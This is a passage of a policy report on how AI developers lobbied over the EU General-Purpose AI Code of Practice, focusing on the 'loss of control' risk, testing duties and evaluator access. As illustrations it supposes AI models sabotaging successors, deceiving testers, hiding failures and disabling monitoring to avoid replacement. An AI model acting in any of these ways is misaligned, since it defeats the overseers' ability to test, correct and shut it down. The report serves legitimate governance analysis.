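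Google's version, which is about mitigation, would make loss of control harder to keep on the list. A developer can train a model to accept shutdown but cannot yet be sure that the training worked. Some of the more dependable safeguards are monitoring, limits on permissions and human approval of risky actions, which are mostly features of the system rather than the model. The chairs suggested monitoring and AI control protocols when they illustrated this risk in the third draft. Someone who applied Google's sentence strictly could therefore have argued for removing loss of control from the list, but Google did not argue for this in its summary.

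A company could also have pointed to other laws, as Microsoft did with manipulation. Article 14 of the AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. But a coding agent that an AI company uses to build its next model is not necessarily high-risk under the Act. The company is then its own customer, so it cannot say that someone else decides the agent's permissions. In a passage about testing, the joint paper did oppose rules for developers that use their own models internally.

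The request about Measure 3.4 comes closest to loss of control in these papers, because power-seeking, collusion and resistance to goal modification appeared only in that measure. The providers' reason was that Measures 3.3 and 3.4 contain "several sociotechnical factors" that typically come with features added to a model later. This is a fair description of access to tools or the number of users, but it does not fit the three propensities. A power-seeking model, for example, most likely acquired that tendency in training.

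The providers nevertheless asked for the whole measure to become voluntary. It seems more likely that they did not consider its parts separately than that they wanted to avoid assessing propensities. They spent two sentences on the request and argued partly that another commitment in the draft already treated the measures as optional.

### How much does the silence on loss of control tell us?

Readers can usually conclude very little from what a company leaves out of a lobby paper, because the company writes about whatever bothers it most. These papers are mainly about copyright, trade secrets and outside testing. In the joint paper, the providers used the words "red line" for outside evaluators' access to their models, and they used no language that strong about the list of risks.

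Still, the providers and Microsoft both reviewed the mandatory list, which included loss of control, and picked one entry to remove. Their silence about loss of control is therefore better evidence than the silence of a company that never discussed the list, though it is far from a statement of support.

A joint paper can also contain only what everyone behind it will accept. If one developer in the group wanted to keep loss of control in the list, the others could not have asked for its removal in the group's name. The providers warned that the paper might not fully express the views of individual companies. The need for agreement cannot explain why Microsoft's April paper, which gives only Microsoft's views, also contains no request to remove loss of control.

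The two risks that the companies challenged are both harms to individuals and society. The companies did not object to the entries on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. This fits poorly with the hypothesis that developers prefer to talk about misuse, since loss of control is the clearest example of a fault in the model itself. The request about discrimination gives the hypothesis some support, since that entry was about a model's own propensities.

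AlgorithmWatch's opposite theory, that the industry dwells on extreme threats to distract from present harms, better explains which risks the companies targeted. But if it were right, we would expect the five papers to contain some enthusiasm for listing loss of control, and they contain none. Another possible explanation is that the companies targeted discrimination and manipulation because they had the best legal arguments against listing them. Other EU rules already covered both to some extent.

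### What the campaigners' investigation found

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group that also campaigns on lobbying, published a joint investigation of the drafting on 30 April 2025. They relied on interviews with insiders and confidential lobby papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to member states. Their two relevant claims concern access to the chairs and coordination between companies.

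According to the investigation, model providers met the chairs in dedicated workshops, while the roughly 350 other organisations had working group meetings and crowded plenaries. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, made up nearly half of the reported workshop invitees. The other organisations submitted questions in advance through an online platform for others to vote on, and the AI Office normally considered only the top ten. A participant from Article 19, a freedom-of-expression group, said they could react to speakers only with emojis.

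Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, and the same participant recalled hearing there that only minor changes were still possible. The investigators' sources also said that the organisers had promised minutes of the provider workshops, but participants never received them. If so, other groups could not answer the providers' arguments about the list because they did not know what those arguments were.

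The investigators reported that Google and Microsoft both wanted to demote "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to an optional risk and argued for this "in identical wording". They concluded that the two supposed competitors had coordinated their positions on minute details of the Code.

The joint paper confirms the coordination and makes it look less mysterious, since companies that endorse a shared position paper will naturally use the same words. The investigators may have had this paper, or a text taken from it, because they quote a complaint about reversing the burden of proof "in relation to copyright law", a phrase that appears in the joint paper. The paper also suggests that the investigation understated how many companies were involved, since the providers write as a group and nothing in the paper limits the group to two.

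Microsoft's own February paper is further evidence of a link, because two of its sentences about technical documentation match the joint paper almost word for word. Microsoft therefore probably helped to write the joint paper or endorsed it, although it could also have borrowed from a draft. The two-page February paper does not contain the identical sentence about discrimination. If the investigators found that sentence in a separate Microsoft document, it was most likely a ten-page paper that Microsoft sent to the economics ministry on the same day.

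The investigators also raised questions about the consultants who supported the AI Office: Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award, Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with several large model providers, and Google, Meta and Microsoft were corporate members of the Centre. Sources told the investigators that the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman in June. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, said such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. The investigators gave no example of a comment on the list of risks that the consultants distorted or left out.

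### Which requests succeeded

| Request | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint paper, February: remove discrimination from the mandatory list | Moved to the optional risks | An example for signatories looking for further risks |
| Joint paper, February: make the further risks in Measure 3.3 voluntary | Mostly optional, but compulsory if foreseeable and specific to high-impact capabilities | Every signatory must draw up its own list of possible risks |
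| Joint paper, February: make the sources of risk in Measure 3.4 voluntary | Compulsory in the scenarios for each selected risk | Compulsory to consider when identifying risks |
| Google and Microsoft, February: keep to what providers can do at the model level | Not adopted as a test for the list | Not adopted as a test for the list |
| Microsoft, April: take manipulation off the mandatory list | Request came after this draft | Still on the list, with no mention of model propensity |

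The companies had one clear success, on discrimination. They also had a partial success on the further risks, but it did not last until July. The chairs did the opposite of what the providers had asked on the sources of risk, which include the propensities behind loss of control.

The chairs also never adopted the model-level test for the list. The closest criterion was that a developer can meaningfully assess a risk, and the chairs deleted it in the same draft in which they demoted discrimination. They justified the shorter list on other grounds.

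### Did lobbying change the list?

In February, the providers asked for discrimination to be removed from the list of risks, and the chairs removed it in March. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that "the tech giants got their way". Two months later, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving privileged access to a few leading US companies.

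The critics have a plausible account of how pressure could have worked. The Code is voluntary, so it would fail if the main developers refused to sign it. Google had cast doubt on whether it would take part, and Meta's top lobbyist had said the company would not sign without significant changes. A civil society representative told the investigators that the drafters would therefore give the companies "enough to get them to sign". In their joint paper, the providers thanked the chairs for considering their concerns about the first draft.

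The Commission rejected the accusation. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Kroet that nobody had received any "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". The second claim is hard to accept, because only providers could attend the provider workshops. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) had listed those workshops as a source of the views behind each draft. But unequal access does not show that a particular request caused a particular change.

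The providers wrote in the joint paper that they were asking for discrimination to be removed from the list of risks "as suggested in the open questions raised by the Chairs" in the feedback form. This remark, which Corporate Europe Observatory does not discuss, is the biggest difficulty for the critics. If it is accurate, the chairs were already considering the change when they invited comments on the second draft in December. They had also warned in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that an unchanged passage "does not indicate permanence".

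The providers' account is our only source for what the form asked about the list. COMMUNIA (2025) published part of the form with its answers, but that part is for the working group on transparency and copyright and has no questions about the list. The chairs might have asked neutrally whether any risk should be removed, and the providers could then have presented this as a suggestion to drop discrimination. Companies might also have used a workshop or comments on the first draft to persuade the chairs to raise the question, in which case lobbying would have mattered, but before the joint paper.

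CDT, which criticized the change, offered another explanation. It attributed the change to a narrow reading of the Act that requires a causal link between high-impact capabilities and a systemic risk. Lawyers could have reached this reading independently of Google, but the providers also recommended it, so the two explanations are compatible.

Developers may also have shaped the list indirectly, if the drafters modelled it on the safety frameworks that companies had written for their own use. In the joint letter that CDT published in March 2025, civil society groups responded to the argument that the shorter list made compliance easy because it followed a safety framework "many companies are already using". They replied that all but one of the company frameworks mentioned in the explainer to the third draft failed to address human rights meaningfully.

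In its comments on the first draft, CDT (2024) had pushed the other way, complaining that the taxonomy neglected proven risks to fundamental rights in favour of "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood". The chairs still removed discrimination, siding with the providers in an open disagreement. This is weak evidence that the providers influenced the chairs, who may have agreed with them on the merits.

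Microsoft failed to get manipulation removed from the list. It made the same arguments that the providers had made about discrimination and added that another part of the Act already covered the risk, much as the chairs had said about the risks they dropped in March. This suggests that such arguments were not enough on their own. The chairs may have thought that advanced capabilities worsen manipulation much more than discrimination. Or Microsoft may have asked too late or with too little support, since no joint paper is known to have backed its request.

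We can conclude only that the providers asked for the kind of change the chairs were probably already considering. Their request may have made the decision easier, but nothing in these papers shows that it was decisive. The providers made no request about loss of control, so the fact that it stayed on the list doesn't show whether the chairs could have resisted pressure to remove it.

### The filings that could change these findings

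The findings above do not draw on eight of the papers in the register, seven of which predate the final Code. Google's 102-page paper is potentially the most important. Google sent it to the economics ministry on 15 January 2025, the deadline for comments on the second draft. It may be a copy of the company's survey answers. COMMUNIA's form had a scale for rating every commitment and measure, from removing it "in its entirety" to leaving it roughly as it was, with up to 3,000 characters to explain each rating. If the form on risk assessment worked the same way, Google's answers would include a judgement on the mandatory list, and possibly on loss of human oversight in particular.

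Google's two other papers probably matter less. Google sent the first, eleven pages long, to the economics ministry on 23 October 2024, the day of the first provider workshop, when there was no draft to comment on. The second went to the finance ministry on 17 February 2025. It has seven pages, like the joint paper, and could be the same text.

Microsoft sent the economics ministry four pages on 13 December 2024, about a month after the first draft, and the ten-page paper on 10 February 2025. It sent eight more pages on 6 June and three on 23 June, while the chairs were revising the Code out of public view. The June papers could show whether Microsoft kept pressing to remove manipulation from the list of risks, and whether it commented on loss of control before the chairs settled the final wording.

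## Which other developers argued for or against listing loss of control?

Only one developer, Hugging Face, openly objected to loss of control by name. In *EU AI Act* (2024), a blog post summarising its comments on the first draft, the company called it "a speculative notion without a clear definition or threat model at this time". (A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a harm would come about.) Meta disputed the case for regulating general-purpose models at all, but did not single out this risk. OpenAI and Anthropic published very little about the list, and none of the documents discussed here shows a developer asking the chairs to keep loss of control on it.

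These findings are based on company statements, press reports, one company's entry in the German lobby register, and papers from trade associations and civil society groups. In its survey form on the first draft, the European Commission promised to keep replies confidential, so outsiders can read only those that respondents chose to publish. The form also limited each comment on the list to 500 characters, or about 80 words, although respondents could attach longer documents.

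### Hugging Face's case against the list

Hugging Face runs a platform on which developers share models and datasets. Corporate Europe Observatory names it among the companies invited to the workshops for model providers. In its post, Hugging Face called the first draft "an important step" and approved of much of the text on transparency. Its main concern was the list of six risks, and it found something wrong with every entry:

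- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons were a remote concern, according to recent research;
- persuasion and manipulation depended too much on context for anyone to evaluate or mitigate them at the model level;
- loss of control was speculative;
- automated AI research was not a risk in itself, and at best made other risks worse;
- cyber offence and discrimination had a better basis in evidence, but it was unclear how they related to anything measurable in a model outside a particular use.

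Loss of control got only that one sentence. Hugging Face asked the chairs to rethink the whole approach to systemic risk, not specifically to delete the entry, but the list it proposed instead leaves out loss of control. That list has three groups of risk: unsuitable use of AI in critical settings, such as a worldwide outage caused by faulty AI-written code; threats to information security, such as large breaches of personal data; and abuse on a much bigger scale, such as hackers using AI to search terabytes of data for weaknesses.

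The company thought the main danger was that businesses would rush immature products into use everywhere and the mistakes would add up. One of its examples was a system that summarises a person's entire history to assign unemployment benefits. On this view, harm starts when people use a model for something it cannot do well. If an automated engineer disabled its employer's monitoring software to avoid being replaced, the incident would count as a badly chosen deployment, and the developer would have no particular duty to find out why the model did it.

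Hugging Face also wanted independent researchers to establish which risks were likely before the chairs settled on a list. It suggested that the AI Office's scientific panel could coordinate the researchers. Developers would supply information about their models and later apply the findings. Hugging Face argued that the list in the first draft followed a few large companies, which had chosen, framed and measured the risks themselves. It said these companies often used elaborate scenarios with little basis in current conditions and made claims that outsiders could not check.

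Hugging Face argued that this would hurt smaller developers most, because they rely on open research and shared tools. Researchers cannot easily build shared tools for a risk when they disagree about its nature. For example, a small team could probably use a public test for biased answers, but it might have to design its own test of whether a model resists being shut down, which a large company can afford to do.

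Hugging Face suggested that the chairs chose the listed risks because several large developers had already published safety frameworks on the same topics and could be expected to accept them in the Code. This was a guess about motives, and the company cited no evidence from the drafting. Still, it counts somewhat against the theory that large developers wanted to avoid discussing faults in their own models, because Hugging Face took part in the process and believed the list suited those developers. Hugging Face's own comments do not support the theory either, because it was about as sceptical of the entry on weapons as of the one on loss of control.

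The second draft came out a week after the blog post. It merged automated AI research with loss of human oversight, which is consistent with Hugging Face's point that such research is not a risk in itself. But the chairs kept loss of human oversight on the list, along with weapons and manipulation. Other respondents may have made the same points, so Hugging Face may not have caused the changes.

### Meta's objection to regulating models at all

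Only fragments of Meta's confidential paper on the second draft are public. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes remarks from it, including one about "regulatory overreach", but none of them concern the list of risks. The investigators, who had apparently seen the paper, named only Google and Microsoft when they described the effort to demote discrimination. This suggests that Meta did not make the same request in that paper, but it is not evidence of what the paper said about loss of control.

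Meta's public statements were just as general. On 4 February 2025 Joel Kaplan, its head of international affairs, told an audience in Brussels that the Code was "unworkable and infeasible", as Agence Europe's *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is “infeasible”* (2025) reported. He complained of "unnecessary hurdles" for Western open-source models.

Meta said more about its view of the risks in a two-page paper, listed under its German subsidiary in the lobby register of the German parliament (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026). Meta sent the paper to two ministries and to members of parliament between 19 May and 13 June 2025, while the chairs were writing the final text. It argued that lawmakers had chosen to regulate general-purpose models without scientific evidence of "new material risks" and without international agreement on definitions, "taxonomies of risk" or methods of evaluation.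 Meta wrote that the feared systemic risks "have not materialised" and that the Commission should pause implementation of the Act for at least two years.

This argument applies equally to every risk on the list, and Meta named none of them. It can hardly be called a request to remove loss of control, although a pause would have suspended the duty to assess that risk too. Hugging Face wanted the chairs to look at different risks, whereas Meta wanted no duties for the time being and wrote that fixing the draft Code would not be enough. Meta may have been more specific in the other papers in its register entry.

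Neither company mentioned in these statements that open models complicate the idea of loss of control. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), it cannot switch off the copies that other people run. A developer of open models could reasonably have asked whether control means that the developer can shut down a model or that whoever runs a copy can. Releasing the weights would itself give up some control if the developer must be able to shut the model down, but would pose no special problem if it is enough that each user can turn off their own copy. This objection would have been more precise than calling the risk speculative.

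### OpenAI, Anthropic and the other developers

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published its replies to the 2024 consultation or to the surveys on the drafts. OpenAI wrote in a July 2025 update to *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024) that it had taken part in drawing up the Code, but did not say what it had asked for. In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, it said it had advocated simpler and more harmonised rules to help start-ups.

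The companies also said almost nothing in favour of covering risks from a model's own behaviour. OpenAI mentioned its Model Spec, a document on how it shapes its models' behaviour, but as an example of its existing practice. When Anthropic announced that it would sign the Code, it used weapons as its example of a catastrophic risk. This slightly supports the theory that developers prefer to talk about misuse, but it is only one phrase in a short announcement. A company that wanted loss of control on the list could also have told the chairs so in private.

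The Future of Life Institute, which compares companies' lobbying on AI rules, found no public information on what Anthropic or xAI had sought from the AI Act. It reported that OpenAI lobbied EU officials in 2023 to exempt models like GPT-4 from strict duties unless someone adapted them for a specific use. Google had also wanted the rules to apply further down the value chain. Both positions resemble the later argument that the Code should leave out risks that depend on how customers use a model, but they concerned the Act as a whole, and the companies took them well before the Code had a list of risks to discuss.

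In the documents discussed here, Mistral, Amazon, IBM, Aleph Alpha and xAI state no individual position on the list. Any of them could have endorsed the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, whose backers are anonymous.

### What trade associations asked for

Trade associations' papers are poor evidence of what any one member thinks, even though the associations often speak for companies that prefer not to speak for themselves. Meta, for instance, lists the German internet association eco among its memberships in the register. In March 2025 eco praised the third draft's treatment of risk, but two months later Meta was telling German ministries that the problems with the Code were "profound".

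eco's *Positionpaper on the third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contains the most detailed comments on the list from an association. Eco, which has about 1,000 member companies, welcomed the focus on high-impact capabilities and the "narrowing of risks". It had one complaint about a particular entry. It considered the definition of harmful manipulation too broad and thought that makers of AI systems were mostly better placed to deal with this risk than makers of models. Microsoft asked for much the same eleven days later. Eco did not mention loss of control, although it had just reviewed a list of four risks that included it.

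ACT | The App Association, which wrote mainly about the needs of small and medium-sized firms, asked the chairs to list only foreseeable risks that are "reasonably related to the intended use cases" of the AI in question. Requiring developers to cover hypothetical or unlikely uses would serve "no public interest", it wrote in its reply to the European Commission's survey on the first draft. It repeated the request almost word for word for the types, nature and sources of systemic risk, and its comments on these did not name loss of control.

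Loss of control would probably have met ACT's test more easily than misuse. No developer intends its model to help build a biological weapon, so that risk is not closely related to any intended use. But companies do intend models to run servers and write code with little supervision, and loss of control could arise directly from that work. A developer could still have argued that loss of control was not foreseeable, so the result would have depended largely on who decided what was foreseeable. ACT did not address that question in its comments on the list.

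Two other interventions in spring 2025 were about administrative burdens. The summary of *Risks to Europe’s Competitiveness within the General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), by the German industry federation BDI, criticised the Code's "highly demanding and costly" reporting and compliance burdens. Twelve European digital associations called the third draft an encouraging but insufficient step and complained about reporting obligations, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. Neither complaint shows what the associations thought of any particular risk.

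Many industry critics also claimed that the drafts went further than the AI Act. Eco insisted that the Code must not add to the Act's requirements, and a commentary on the industry blog Project DISCO claimed that the third draft introduced measures with "no legal basis". The critics made this argument about matters such as copyright, external testing and the definition of open-source models. It would have been difficult to make about loss of control, because Recital 110 of the Act mentions problems of control.

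### Critics and supporters in civil society

The digital-rights group CDT Europe, the Center for Democracy and Technology's organisation in Brussels, was among the sharpest critics of the list. In its comments on the first draft, it described loss of control as "quite fuzzily conceptualised" and lacking clear evidence of severe risk. It had similar doubts about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of trust in the media. It also complained that discrimination came last on the list, despite a large body of research on bias in existing models, and that privacy was missing.

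CDT Europe worried about the order because developers have limited time and money and would give priority to whatever the Code highlighted. It asked the chairs to:

- broaden the entry on discrimination, by dropping the words "large-scale" and "illegal";
- add sexual abuse material involving children and intimate images made without consent;
- add invasions of privacy and mass surveillance;
- reorder the list from the least to the most speculative risk, or say that the order was random.

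CDT Europe wanted loss of control moved lower on a longer list, not deleted, which is a milder position than its language suggests. Google and Microsoft also complained that some of the risks were hard to evaluate, but they asked for a shorter list, starting with the removal of discrimination, the entry CDT Europe most wanted to strengthen.

The evidence that CDT Europe cited works better against the entries on misuse than against loss of control. CDT Europe relied mainly on a 2024 paper on open models by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, and on a US government report on the same subject, to argue that there was little proof of a substantial "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what existing technology already makes possible. Meta later cited the same two works in its paper to the German ministries. Comparing a model with existing technology makes sense for misuse by a criminal, who could use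 a search engine if there were no chatbot. It makes much less sense for a model that deceives its own developer, because that risk doesn't exist without the model.

Other groups wanted the chairs to go further. ALLAI's *Draft GPAI Code of Practice Feedback* (2024) proposed adding seven risks to the list, including "loss of human agency and autonomy". This is related to loss of control but differs from it, because people could hand over so many decisions to AI that they no longer run their own affairs, even if every model follows instructions and can be switched off. The Code's second draft mentioned harm to human agency, but placed it among the additional risks. ALLAI also asked for a method of forecasting risks, so it evidently did not think the Code should wait until a harm had been documented.

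### Is loss of control too speculative to list?

The word "speculative" covered several complaints, some easier to answer than others. Hugging Face and CDT Europe were right to object to the definition when they did, because the circular wording in the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* didn't help anyone who had to design a test. That was a reason to rewrite the entry, and the chairs did.

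They also partly supplied the missing threat model by requiring scenarios of harm and giving the example of a model that sabotages its successors. Such a scenario shows what testers should look for, though not that the event is likely.

The main disagreement was over how likely loss of control is. CDT Europe accepted that the Act defines risk by both the probability and the severity of harm. By that definition, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a failure that hurts ten million people carries about the same expected harm as a near-certain failure that hurts ten thousand. But CDT Europe objected that nobody had good grounds for estimating the probability, so a poorly supported risk could rise to the top of the list because its outcome was frightening.

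The chairs did not answer this directly in their notes on the second draft, but their selection criteria, which included international recognition and workable assessment methods, amount to a partial reply. Fuller reasons may be in the two FAQs and the Explainer that accompanied the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

The best reply is that listing a risk requires a developer to test for it, not to believe in it. If the tests find nothing, the developer has spent some weeks on them and has better evidence than anyone had before. If the chairs had wrongly removed the risk, the first evidence of it might have been an accident. Waiting for documented cases is especially unreliable here, because few cases will be documented if a model deceives its testers.

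The chairs' criteria about recognition and assessment keep this reasoning from putting any imaginable catastrophe on the list, because they exclude dangers that nobody can yet investigate. They do not exclude loss of control, because evaluators can at least test for it in a simulated workplace.

Lawmakers had put the subject into the Act, in Recital 110's passage on control, before the chairs wrote their first draft. This answers Hugging Face's suspicion that the list simply followed large companies' frameworks, whatever those frameworks contained. Hugging Face cited the same recital on major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors to support its own proposals, but left out the passage on control.

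The complaint about resources is harder to dismiss. In March 2025 the chairs dropped discrimination from the mandatory list and kept loss of control, which was close to what CDT Europe had feared. But listing one risk never required dropping the other, and most of the few providers the drafters had in mind could presumably afford to test for both.

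## Did developers try to weaken the duties that apply to loss of control?

Yes, but they asked for lighter duties on all the listed risks and never singled out loss of control in their papers. Of the nine requests compared below, one succeeded, five partly succeeded and three failed. External evaluation stayed compulsory, with exemptions, and so did protecting model weights. The most important change for loss of control was that the final text no longer requires a full assessment before a developer starts using a model internally.

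The requests come from the joint provider paper of February 2025 and Microsoft's papers of February and April. Microsoft's April paper is also the main evidence here for the third draft's detailed measures. Microsoft wrote it to get those measures changed, so it may overstate how burdensome they were.

### Why the duties matter as much as the list

A company that disliked having loss of control on the list of mandatory risks could ask for easier tests instead of trying to remove it. If a developer could meet its duty by asking a finished model a hundred questions about whether it would accept being shut down, the risk would still be on the list, but the developer would do almost no work and nobody would learn much from the answers.

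Five duties seem to matter most for loss of control:

- Testing during training lets evaluators see how a model behaves before it is skilled enough to hide anything.
- Rules on internal use cover the period when only the developer's own staff work with a model, often with generous permissions.
- Independent testers with deep access can look for signs of deception that do not show up in a model's answers.
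- Protection of the weights matters because switching a model off achieves little if another copy is running elsewhere.
- Incident reports tell the AI Office about failures that a developer might prefer to keep quiet.

These duties also help against misuse, but an outside criminal usually cannot access a model before its release, while a model can deceive its developer or sabotage a successor months before then.

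### Testing during training and before internal use

Measure 6.2 of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* required signatories to assess risks during training at milestones they had set in advance. The chairs suggested a milestone for every two- to four-fold increase in effective compute (roughly the computing power used, adjusted for better training methods). If a model was approaching a high tier of risk, the developer had to collect more evidence before passing the next milestone.

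The providers' *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* called parts of this overly prescriptive, because fixed milestones "may or may not be relevant in a particular situation". They have a point, since new abilities do not appear on a schedule. But a developer that chooses when to test can put off an inconvenient test. Regular testing is also especially useful for assessing loss of control, because it can show whether a model's false reports stopped just as it learned to recognise tests, in which case the improvement may not be real.

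Samwald and colleagues kept the duty in the final text but left the timing to developers. Each signatory chooses its own "trigger points", for example based on time, training compute or who has access, and justifies them in its safety framework. The tests at these points can be "lighter-touch" and do not have to meet the chapter's standards for rigorous evaluation.

The second draft was stricter about internal use. Measure 6.3 required an assessment before a developer deployed a model "internally or externally". The developer had to record the evidence in a Model Report, where it explains to the AI Office how it assessed the model and why it went ahead. Measure 6.4 then required the developer to reassess the model at least every six months during internal or external deployment.

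The providers thought rules for developers that deploy their own models internally would be disproportionate, because all deployers already have duties under the AI Act. They also thought Measure 6.3 was unnecessary if a developer had already dealt with the risks during training. A developer could also have argued that it may try out many internal versions for every model it releases, and that formally assessing each one would slow research, including safety research.

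The comparison with other deployers is weak, though, because the Act's duties for high-risk systems may not cover an internal coding agent. Ordinary businesses also buy models that the developer has already assessed for release, whereas the developer's own engineers are the first to rely on them.

The final text requires a full assessment "at least before placing the model on the market" but doesn't require one before internal use begins. Some protection remains, because a signatory may proceed with developing or using a model only if it considers the risks acceptable, and the glossary's definition of use includes the signatory's own. The Model Report must also describe how the signatory uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, but the signatory doesn't have to send the report until release.

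### Repeat assessments

The providers wanted to replace the six-monthly re-evaluations with evaluations after "material changes", so that safety staff could do more useful work. Repeating a test on an unchanged model usually wastes time, but an old result can become unreliable even if the model stays the same, for example if researchers invent a better test for deception.

The final text is close to what the providers wanted. A signatory must update the Model Report for its most capable models on the market at least every six months, unless the models' capabilities, propensities and affordances are unchanged. A major advance in evaluation methods is a separate reason to update the report.

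The chairs had already dropped the numerical targets that went with these duties. In the second draft, one target was to re-run all evaluations relevant to the highest risk tier every six months. Another was for the engineering hours spent on drawing out a model's abilities in such evaluations to equal 75% of those spent on the company's largest internal non-safety project. Microsoft complained in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* that fixed percentages of engineering hours would lock in current methods and discourage automation. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* contained no such targets for any measure.

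### Early adequacy assessments

In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft asked the chairs to remove Measure II.9.2, which required an adequacy assessment for each model. This assessment checks whether a developer's safety framework is good enough for the models it is building. Four weeks after notifying the authorities that a model would fall into the systemic-risk class, the developer had to submit forecasts of the model's capabilities, its possible risks and plans for dealing with them.

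Microsoft argued that in most cases training would not be finished by then, so the result would be "premature, incomplete, and misleading". This is a good argument about propensities, because much of a model's behaviour depends on the later stages of training. An early forecast of how often a model will deceive people could be little better than a guess.

A rough forecast can still be useful if it gets safeguards in place on time. A company that expects its next model to be able to tamper with training data should have monitoring ready before engineers start using the model. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, welcomed the third draft's mechanism for sharing information before deployment, probably meaning the forecasting measure. It thought a stronger version would raise the chance of finding and managing risks in time.

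Microsoft got most of what it wanted. The final text does not require a separate early assessment for each model. Signatories assess their framework every 12 months after release, or sooner if they have reason to think it no longer works. The providers had also asked for annual assessments, though they would have preferred none. Signatories must still estimate in the framework when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached.

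### Testing models with tools and permissions

Measure 10.5 of the second draft required developers to evaluate a model with the same tools, and in the same kind of system, that they planned to use it with. Developers that only supplied models to others had to make their licensees run such tests. The providers objected that policing licences between businesses was impractical, and impossible for open-source models. Microsoft again pointed to the Act's separate rules for AI systems, and wanted developers to treat the wider system only as "an optional risk management indicator".

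A developer cannot foresee everything its customers will build, but testing a model without any tools would give reassuring results no matter how dangerous its tendencies were.

The chairs dropped the duty to make licensees run tests but kept system-level conditions in the developer's own tests. The final text requires evaluations to match a model's expected use, including equivalent tools, when the developer plans that use or already knows that similar models are used that way.

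### Should outside evaluation be optional?

The second draft required a developer to get an outside assessment of a risk if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. The providers wanted outside assessment to be optional, and encouraged only if both conditions applied. A large AI company with its own team of evaluators would almost never have met both, however dangerous its new model was. Microsoft made a similar proposal in April, but added the condition that the developer could find qualified assessors.

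The developers gave legal and practical reasons. Microsoft pointed out that Recital 114 of the Act allows internal or external testing as appropriate. It also argued that the science of evaluation is young, that few outsiders can assess these risks and that no standards exist for judging their work. Requiring every developer to hire from the same few organisations could delay releases or lead companies to pay for superficial tests that give false comfort. According to the chairs' notes on the second draft, providers also feared that outside assessment would become a form of approval before release.

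Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, argues in *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* that evaluation should be required. It says independent assessment brings in a broader range of expertise and builds trust that the results are objective. Even excellent in-house evaluators work for a company that wants to release the model.

The chairs moved away from the developers' position. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that the third draft made it harder for providers to exempt themselves from independent assessment, but thought the safeguards overall had become much weaker since the first draft.

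### The final rule and its exemptions

Under the final text, a signatory must have independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk it has identified. A signatory that uses either of the two exemptions must justify doing so in its Model Report.

The first exemption applies if the company cannot find qualified outside testers. It has to start looking early, for instance with a public call that stays open for 20 business days. If the search fails, the company may rely on its own tests but must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exemption addresses the complaint that testers are scarce, but it may also excuse companies most often where tests are hardest to design, as they probably are for loss of control.

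The second exemption is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The comparison covers one risk at a time and has three main conditions:

- the developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about;
- the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences;
- the developer knows of no difference, for example in propensities or safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

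The developer must also know the reference model well, so it will usually choose one of its own. Companies could no longer simply point to a competitor's model already on the market, as the second draft might have allowed. The exemption probably developed from the "safe originator models" in the third draft. Hugging Face had welcomed that draft's attempt to avoid duplicated work on models derived from other models.

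This test works better for capabilities than for propensities. A company might retrain a model to finish more of its tasks and get one that has the same benchmark scores but hides its failures more often. The third condition would rule out the exemption only if the company had noticed the change or had other good reason to suspect a higher risk. A model released before July 2025 can also serve as a reference without a full assessment under the chapter, provided the company has no reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable. But a new flagship model will rarely qualify for the exemption, because companies normally release one when it is more capable than the last.

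### The "red line" on access

The providers called grey-box, white-box and "non-restrictive" access for outside evaluators a red line. White-box access lets evaluators examine a model's weights and internal workings, while grey-box access shows them only some of these. The providers wanted to limit evaluators to an API, through which they could send requests and receive answers.

Their main reason was security. Every additional person or computer with access to the weights is another way for the weights to leak, and the same draft required developers to reduce the number of people with direct access. The providers saw a conflict between these duties, and there was indeed some tension.

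But the draft had partly dealt with this. Signatories were only asked to work towards giving more evaluators grey- and white-box access, after weighing the benefits against the security risks. The rule on non-restrictive access applied to models already in use and allowed safeguards against abuse. The chairs noted that few respondents had objected to this rule in the first draft.

API access is often enough to test for misuse, because evaluators can switch off the safeguards and see what the model produces. It is less useful for detecting deception, since a deceptive model that recognises the test may give the same answers as an honest one. Examining the model's internal activity might help tell them apart, but researchers cannot yet rely on this.

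Under the final text, both external evaluators and the company's own get access to the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and versions with few safeguards, but only "as appropriate" and with security measures. For independent testing after release, API access is enough, although some evaluators must receive the version with the fewest safeguards.

The providers also tried to stop outside assessors from publishing their results, but did not succeed. For testing after release, companies can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days and may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules.

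### Does the Code treat the model itself as a security threat?

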